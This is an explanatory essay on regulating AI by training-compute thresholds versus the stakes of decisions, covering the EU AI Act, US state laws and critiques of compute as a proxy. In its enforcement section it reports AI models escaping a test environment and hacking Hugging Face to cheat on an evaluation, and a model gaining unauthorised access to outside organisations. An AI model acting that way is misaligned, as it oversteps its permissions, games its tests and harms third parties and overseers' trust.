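# Regulating AI by the capability of the model or by the stakes of the decision

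## Two places to draw the line: the model and the decision

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) impose heavier duties where more is at stake, so legislators have to decide what triggers those duties. One option is the capability of the model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, so that duties begin once a model is powerful enough. The other is the decision, so that duties begin when someone uses AI to refuse a loan, cut a benefit or choose a military target, whether the software is the newest language model or a small statistical model with a dozen inputs.

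A model-level threshold is a legal line that applies to a model because of how its developer trained it or what it can do, regardless of how it is used. A decision-level threshold applies to a use of AI because of how the decision affects people, regardless of which model is used. Some statutes call the trigger a "consequential decision", meaning one with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, though their definitions differ. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of threshold. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act sorts AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by what they can do.

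A threshold determines only which models or uses a law covers, while a duty is what the people responsible for them must then do. Arguments about AI law often confuse the two. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) split the design of a model rule into five choices: the risks to counter, the models that could pose them, the metric that picks out those models, the value of the metric at which duties begin, and the duties themselves. Their rule of thumb is that the cruder the metric, the less burdensome and more provisional the duty should be. A count of arithmetic operations would be a poor reason to ban a model, but it may be a good reason to require the developer to send the government a report.

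### Scale of consequence

Scale of consequence here means how much is at stake in a use of AI: how many people it affects, how badly, how likely the harm is, and whether anyone can undo it. These four factors are not specific to AI. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, takes them from older human-rights practice, under the names scope, scale, probability and reversibility.

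The AI Act defines risk more narrowly in *Article 3*, as only the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The missing factors appear in *Article 7*, which lists what the Commission must weigh before it adds a new use to the high-risk list. These criteria include how intense the harm would be, whether it could affect many people or one group in particular, and how easily the outcome could be corrected or reversed. They also include factors that a count of victims would miss, such as whether people can realistically opt out and how much power the organisation using the system has over them.

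For a system that makes many similar decisions, a simple product gives a first estimate:

expected harm = number of decisions × error rate × loss per error

Suppose a lender's system decides 200,000 applications a year, gets 2 per cent of them wrong, and each error costs the applicant €500. The expected harm is €2 million a year. Now suppose a hospital system ranks 400 emergency patients, gets 1 per cent wrong, and each error costs the equivalent of €500,000. That also comes to €2 million.

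Few people would regard the two as equally serious, in large part because only the lender's mistakes can be reversed. The lender can reopen 4,000 files and pay compensation, but there is no remedy for a patient who died waiting. The product doesn't capture this difference, because it treats both a loss that lasts until the appeal and a permanent loss as sums of money. Under *Article 7*, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

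The product also leaves out errors that occur together. Take 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 1 per cent, so that the expected number of errors is 100. If 10,000 clerks each decide one case and err independently, the total will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. If a single model decides every case and its errors all stem from one fault, there is a 99 per cent chance of no errors and a 1 per cent chance of 10,000. The average is 100 either way. In between, the variance of the total is

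N × e × (1 − e) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

where N is the number of decisions, e the error rate and ρ the correlation between any two errors. With ρ at zero the standard deviation is about 10. With ρ at only 0.01 it is already about 100. An appeals office that can absorb a hundred scattered mistakes may be helpless before several thousand in the same week.

Even a regulator who cares only about decisions has some reason to look at models, because institutions that use the same model can share its errors. If a hundred banks and benefit offices build on one model, a fault in it can affect all of them at once, while each one's own error figures look modest.

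For many of the harms that worry legislators, though, nobody can calculate the product. When a developer finishes training a model, the number of decisions it will influence and its error rates are still unknown. If someone uses the model to help build a weapon, there is no series of decisions to count. A law that has to apply before the harm occurs must be based on something regulators can measure by then.

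### Training, use and the people responsible

The most common early measurement is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP per second is a different quantity that measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled.

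The computing figures in AI law are so large that they are hard to grasp without a comparison. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 A100s a week, though real runs are slower. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, based on optimistic 2024 rental prices and excluding staff and failed experiments.

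The AI Act applies this measurement to general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can competently do a wide range of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. It uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models.

The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. A company that sells a language model is a provider, and a bank that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Model-level thresholds apply mainly to providers because only they know how the model was trained, though the deployer usually knows more about the decision.

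A model's abilities can change after the main training run. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, for example to make a general model good at medical questions. According to Heim and Koessler, it usually takes about 1 per cent of the computation of the original run, yet fine-tuning and other later improvements can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Distillation is training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another, so that it gains some of the older model's abilities without repeating all of its training.

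Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers or acts. One answer takes very little compared with training, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that the running total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

### Proxies, and the two ways they go wrong

Training compute is an easily measured proxy for what the legislator wants to control, and Heim and Koessler defend it as such. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model tends to be more dangerous in the wrong hands and more widely relied upon, though none of these relationships is strict.

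A proxy for danger can burden the developer of a very large model that turns out to pose little danger, and it can miss a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Lowering the threshold covers more harmless models, while raising it misses more dangerous ones. Only a better proxy reduces both errors at once, and better proxies are harder to apply. Testing what a model can do, for example, tracks danger more closely than counting the operations used to train it, but it requires skilled people and a finished model.

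Legislators accept this trade-off outside AI too. Heim and Koessler note that the EU's Digital Services Act places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The number of users is easy to check and roughly tracks a platform's reach, although a platform doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 45 million.

Decision-level thresholds also rely on proxies, though less obviously. A category such as "credit" stands in for serious effects on people's lives, but it covers both a mortgage and a €300 limit on a store card. The category is more closely tied to the harm than an operation count is, but someone still has to judge which uses belong in it.

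### From uses to models

European legislators began by regulating the decisions AI is used for. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI systems by the risk of their use. It banned some uses, set strict requirements for high-risk ones, and left most of the rest alone. The classification depended on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents.

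A model that can do almost anything has no specific intended purpose. In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, followed this reasoning in a compromise text. That text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), provided that general-purpose systems should not count as having an intended purpose, and that putting one on the market should not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

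That position did not last. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a history of the legislation, records that the Council added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022. Parliament followed in June 2023 with a layered approach that also covered foundation models, the large models on which other products build. By then ChatGPT had made the lack of rules for such models hard to ignore. The news service Agence Europe reported during the final negotiations that France, Germany and Italy still pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models, but Parliament's approach largely prevailed. The deal of 9 December 2023 kept the original sorting by use and added a chapter on models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the text now in force, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk class.

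The United States federal government arrived at a compute threshold through national security. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined the models of concern partly by ability, such as the ability to help non-experts make biological weapons or to automate powerful cyberattacks. But the Commerce Department needed a rule it could apply immediately. Until it wrote a more exact one, developers had to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, which suggests the drafters recognised that a single threshold would miss small specialised models in a dangerous field.

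Developers only had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the model's files and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its replacement in this area is a voluntary scheme that identifies models by their cyber abilities. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP during 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, so the order's threshold would have begun to matter in the same year the order was revoked.

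California came close to enacting a much stricter model-level law. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or by a system's "actual risks".

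Newsom objected to SB 1047's use of a model's size as a proxy for its risk. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, which would leave the public with a "false sense of security", while large models would face strict standards even when performing the most basic functions. The bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He did not oppose regulation in general, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

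*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published within weeks in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, replied that compute should only select which models are tested for dangerous abilities, and that the test results should determine any restrictions. Without this filter, every new model would need expensive testing that startups, unlike large companies, could not afford. The article conceded that compute is a poor guide to harms such as racial bias or non-consensual sexual imagery.

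The reply is right on the narrow point. Somebody has to assess a model's "actual risk", and the law has to state whose models need assessing, which brings back a threshold of some kind. Newsom's point about deployment still holds, because the number of operations used to train a model does not show whether it is sorting holiday photographs or parole applications. But his point does not address the danger Wiener had in mind, because a person who uses a model to plan an attack will not register the project as a high-risk deployment.

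### Two tests for any threshold

One question to ask of every threshold, wherever a legislator draws it, is whether it tracks the scale of consequence. If it does, the cases above the line affect more people, or do them worse, more likely or more lasting harm, than the cases below it. A threshold can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a count of users tracks how many people are affected but does not show whether the harm is permanent.

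The other question is how the cost of getting below the line, without changing the consequences, compares with the cost of complying. A company facing €1 million in compliance costs has an obvious reason to spend €10,000 avoiding them. Heim and Koessler rate training compute highly on this measure because a developer who uses less of it will generally get a weaker model. But their argument assumes a fixed architecture and training algorithm, and developers can also make a model more capable through distillation, fine-tuning or more computation when the model is used.

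The usual way to avoid a threshold based on decisions is deployment framing, which means describing or arranging a use of AI so that it falls outside the threshold. An employer might use the same software to rank applicants and reject the same people, but describe the ranking as advice to a recruiter. If that description is enough under the law, the employer can avoid the threshold for about the cost of rewriting the manual.

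## How a model-level threshold works

Under a model-level threshold, the developer estimates how much computation a model will take to train and compares the estimate with the figure in the law. If the estimate is higher, the developer notifies the regulator, accepts the classification or argues against it, and takes on the duties. The EU's AI Act has rules for each of these steps and the American state laws are simpler, so most of the detail below comes from the Act.

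### Estimating the training compute

For the most common design of language model, the developer needs only two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model that training sets. The other is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model processes during training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

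C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations per parameter per token.

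Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes out much lower:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

These are roughly the dimensions of two models in the Llama 3 family, which Meta released in 2024. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP. The larger model's training compute is almost four times the threshold, and the smaller one's is 63 per cent of it. Compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so the 70-billion-parameter model would also cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

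The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those P should include only the active ones. A developer can also ignore the model's design and count machine time:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of processors, L is the running time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one processor and U is the average share of that peak the developer achieves. Suppose a company runs 16,000 Nvidia H100 processors for 70 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The Commission puts that peak at 989 trillion operations per second for each processor, so the result is again about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

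The Commission lets providers choose their estimation method, as long as they judge the estimate accurate to within 30 per cent. With that margin, a model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold. Neither of the two worked cases falls in that range.

The total can depend more on which computation a provider includes than on the arithmetic. Under the guidelines, a provider should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities toward the systemic-risk threshold, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text that another model wrote). If the provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, unless the data are public.

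Counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data can push a model over the threshold. Suppose that half a trillion of the smaller model's 15 trillion training tokens are synthetic, chosen as the best tenth of 5 trillion tokens generated by the 405-billion-parameter model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all 5 trillion adds about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total rises to just over 10^25 FLOP, although the finished model is the same size and has processed the same amount of text.

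When counting compute, providers may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the original training of any larger model whose outputs they distil. They must count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so switching to lower-precision arithmetic does not reduce the total.

### The lower line for general-purpose models

The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies only to general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines without a numerical test. The Commission's guidelines therefore add an indicative criterion. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

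The Commission based its threshold of 10^23 FLOP on eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters each, whose training compute it estimated at 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, while another with 600 million exceeds it because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

The criterion is only a guide. A model that only transcribes speech, only plays chess or only forecasts the weather is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. In exceptional cases, an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can qualify. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

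A provider whose model crosses only this lower threshold mainly has to keep documentation for companies that build on the model and for regulators who ask, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models can be exempt from the documentation requirement, but they lose that exemption if they enter the systemic-risk class.

### Presumption, notice and rebuttal

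Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute is only evidence of such capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them unless its provider shows that it does not.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the model's training compute before the main training run begins. A provider can therefore give notice before the model exists. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep tracking the total, because later training might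 take the model over it.

The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for test results, or forecasts of them based on smaller models, and recommends adding details of the model's design, its data and the tools it will use. Safeguards do not count in the provider's favour at this stage because, in the Commission's view, a model that refuses dangerous requests still poses a risk that the provider must manage. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider, but it can reopen the case if the facts change.

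The legal standard compares a model with "the most advanced models", so it rises as the technology improves. The guidelines confirm that this phrase does not refer to a fixed level of capability. A model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP was near the front of the field in 2024, but at the end of 2026 its provider could reasonably argue that it no longer is. The compute threshold for the presumption has not changed, however, so more and more providers must either accept the classification or make that argument.

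In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it adopts itself under authority the legislators gave it. An internal note from early 2026 included a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

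The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments dated 8 July, changed other parts of the Act but not the threshold, which is still 10^25 in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July. Raising it to 10^26 would take the 405-billion-parameter model out of the presumption and leave its provider with the documentation duties, unless the Commission brought the model back in by other means.

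### Designation below the line

The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. *Annex XIII*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, sets out the criteria. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, what the model can take in and produce, how it performs in tests, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use.

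The last criteria concern a model's reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider makes it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission also considers the number of registered end users. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example could enter the class if enough companies built on it, even though it was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

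Reach is more closely related to the scale of a model's consequences than training compute is, but it is still crude, because ten thousand bakeries that use a model to write menus count as much as ten thousand clinics that use it to sort patients. Regulators also can't measure reach until the model is on sale, so it doesn't provide the early warning that makes training compute attractive.

The Commission's research service published a study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. But according to an internal note described by LexisNexis, the Commission had lowered the priority of several items for 2026, including systemic-risk criteria. So for now, training compute is likely to be the main criterion for selecting models.

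When the Commission designates a model under these criteria, the provider's duties start once the Commission informs it. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if there are new reasons for one. If a provider should have notified the Commission and did not, its duties run from the day the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine it for failing to notify.

### What the provider must then do

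Article 55, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model by current methods, including adversarial testing, which tries to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Finally, they must protect the model and the machines that hold it against attack.

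A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property or the environment. The guidelines add major security breaches, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems. The duty to assess and reduce risk lasts for the model's whole life, which the Commission interprets as starting with the main training run, not at release.

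The article does not set a required test result or a maximum level of risk. Most of the providers concerned have addressed this by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety chapter commits them to examine four risks in particular: large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing, but as the European Parliament notes, only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

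Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, like the 2024 model in the worked example, have extra time to comply, until 2 August 2027.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers to start with technical talks with providers and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

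The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

The Commission had reason to hurry. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. In September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

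Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed in October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests to Anthropic concerned a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

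Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, and its wording can support either view. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research and development before placing them on the market, so the Act may not cover damage a model does during an internal test. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and cyberattacks count as serious incidents. If a court rejects the Commission's reading, the Act would do little to constrain a dangerous model until its developer decided to sell it.

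Staffing also limits the regulator. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. If forty models pass the compute threshold, the unit will have less than one person per model. An outdated threshold therefore affects the regulator as well as the companies, because staff spend time on models that cross it without being especially dangerous.

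### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which its legislature amended in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026), of George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, believes the states coordinated the three laws, since the laws share their scope, definitions and core obligations.

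The American threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. Neither worked example reaches it. To do so, the 405-billion-parameter model would need about 41 trillion training tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. The state laws also impose their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The AI Act has no revenue test for systemic risk.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
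|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk |
| Independent audit | Not in Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

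Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million. A young company can raise that much from investors long before it sells anything, so it can train such a model while its revenue is still below the threshold. In California, such a company still has to publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework.

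The main duty in SB 53 is to have a framework in which a large developer explains how it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles incidents. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the yearly updates to the framework, the quarterly summaries to regulators and the incident reports as a continuing feedback loop. The developer sets its own limits, since the statute does not fix an acceptable level of risk, and the state can then penalise the developer for breaking them.

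The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's 3 per cent fine would come to $600 million, so the EU law puts much more pressure on a developer that would rather pay than comply.

A framework is weaker when the developer that wrote it also enforces it, and the other two states have each tried to address this. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office to oversee the developers. Illinois requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, which Dunne notes no other American jurisdiction does. They must also publish their safety plans and file annual reports on independent testing of their models, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. An auditor can establish whether a company follows its plan, but judging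 whether the plan is strict enough is harder and depends on how much freedom the auditor has to criticise it.

All of this effort targets catastrophic risk, which the states define by casualties and monetary damage. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives California's figures as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Deaths also count towards the 50. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

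The law covers models based on their compute, and these numbers determine what the developer of a covered model has to look for. A lender's system that wrongs 4,000 applicants a year would never meet the definition, because the individual harms are small and don't come from a single incident.

### The federal proposals

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a model-level threshold of its own. Proposals included the FRONTIER Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and a draft in the Senate.

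One federal bill, known as GAAIA, would build on the state laws, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute. Section 111 of the bill would impose transparency and incident-reporting duties similar to those in California and New York. Section 112 would set up independent verification organisations, private companies that audit the developers, in a scheme that resembles the Illinois approach. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run both schemes. It would leave the government's standards institute, which it is now part of, and receive $100 million a year.

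CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier models. Illinois passed its bill days after President Trump cancelled a plan to give the federal government power to vet such models, Developments Today reports. The CSIS paper still finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

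### Whether a human has to decide anything

Virkkunen, speaking in Dublin about the information requests, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but Article 55 does not require a person to make any particular decision. A provider can test its model, reduce the risks it finds, report every incident and secure its servers, and still sell the model to customers who let it act alone. The Code of Practice includes loss of human control as a risk to assess and reduce.

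The main duties in the state laws have the same gap. California's definition of a catastrophe refers in part to the absence of human oversight, so a developer must consider whether its model might commit a crime unsupervised. The developer must also explain in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. This duty comes closest to a rule about who decides, but it concerns a company's decision about its product, and the statute does not require a named person to make that decision. Illinois adds an auditor, who examines the developer's practices but has no say over what the model does for a customer.

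The few decisions these laws create concern the model as a whole, such as whether the company releases it or the Commission recalls it. This is partly because nobody can list a model's later uses while the provider is still training it. If a bank uses the 405-billion-parameter model to turn down mortgage applications, Article 55 does not require a loan officer to read any of the files.

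## How well compute and capability tests track consequence

A law with a compute threshold relies on three inferences: that more training compute makes a model more capable, that a more capable model could do more harm, and that a model that could do more harm will do more in practice. Even if each inference holds most of the time, compute may be a poor predictor of actual harm. Suppose capability depends only on compute, potential harm only on capability, and actual harm only on potential harm, each in a linear relationship with a correlation of 0.8. The correlation between compute and actual harm is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute explains only about a quarter of the variation in harm.

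Nobody has measured how closely compute and capability test results correlate with consequences. The evidence is strongest for the link between compute and capability, and weakest for the link between possible harm and actual harm.

### From compute to capability

When researchers train similar language models with increasing amounts of compute, the models' loss, which measures how badly they predict text, falls along a predictable curve known as a scaling law. Models with lower loss also tend to do better on tests of ability. Heim and Koessler base their defence of compute thresholds on this pattern and on some practical advantages. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a company that rents out the processors can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

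Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU and the US both relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies already record processor hours and power use for billing, and software using this kind of data has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work, and regulators cannot get these records from a cloud company if a developer uses its own data centre.

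Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so any fixed compute threshold may soon be obsolete. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on the essay, gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones. For instance, Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) outperforms Falcon 180B (180 billion). The primer attributes such results to cleaner data, better techniques after the main training run, and new model designs.

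The Falcon example is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained the small Llama model on about 15 trillion. By the usual approximation, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama about 7.2 × 10^23, so Falcon was 22 times larger but used only about five times as much compute. Hooker's point still holds in a milder form, since seven months after Falcon's release another company produced a better model with about a fifth of the compute.

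Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust, and that Hooker misjudges what the threshold is for. They want it as a first filter, so that regulators know which models exist and developers invest in understanding the risks. A filter can leave the models above the line unranked and fails only if a dangerous model stays below it, and neither Falcon nor the small Llama was close to the most capable models. Transformer adds that the leading models arrive in waves, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 having roughly equal abilities and using similar amounts of compute.

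More serious evidence against using compute as a proxy came in 2025. In a post written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, described three ways in which compute was becoming less reliable.

Some training operations add far more capability than others. Reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through a problem to the right answer, is especially productive. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built its o1 model on GPT-4o with less than 10 per cent more compute. With that training and more time to work on each answer, the model's score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI says the same compute used for more ordinary training would have changed the results very little.

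If a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the main run and adds 10 per cent for reasoning training, the total is 8.8 × 10^24. The model stays below the EU's threshold, although the reasoning training may have improved its abilities more than several times as much extra computation in the main run would have.

This evidence also undermines a recommendation by Heim and Koessler, who wanted regulators to count only the main training run. They argued that later training was not covered by scaling laws and used at most about 14 per cent as much compute as the main run in the large models they knew of. By 2025 Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. The European Commission's broader count is safer, but it adds up operations of very unequal value.

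Epoch AI also objects that a compute threshold can miss compute used on other models that help train the regulated one. A developer may use one model to write training text for another, or train a reward model to grade the other model's answers during training. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic text took about a quarter as much compute as the main training run. The AI Act includes synthetic data in the total, but President Biden's executive order did not. Epoch AI found that neither accounted for reward models, though the Commission's broad wording about everything that contributes to capabilities could arguably cover them.

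The remaining objection is that people rarely use a model on its own. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, gives a model access to files and other software, and OpenAI's o3 scored much higher with tools than without them. Adding tools requires no training compute, so a developer can release a more capable system without getting any closer to the threshold.

Epoch AI still doesn't recommend abandoning compute. Developers allocate most of it before training, auditors can examine it afterwards, and new abilities will probably keep appearing first where companies spend the most. *Transformer* had already proposed fixes for the reasoning problem, such as counting more kinds of compute or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The second fix requires testing models below the threshold, which is the expense the threshold was supposed to avoid.

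How much these flaws matter depends on the duty that the test triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well. It also argues that a mistake about who must register does little damage, because it only means that some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. That argument is weaker for the EU's systemic-risk class, whose duties go well beyond paperwork.

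### What a fixed number means after two years

Legislators have set fixed thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but the technology keeps changing. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some drops have been much steeper than that average. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold drop.

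The average comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) expresses it as a fall of 47 per cent every quarter since 2023. Other methods give different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 25-fold on another. It also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance.

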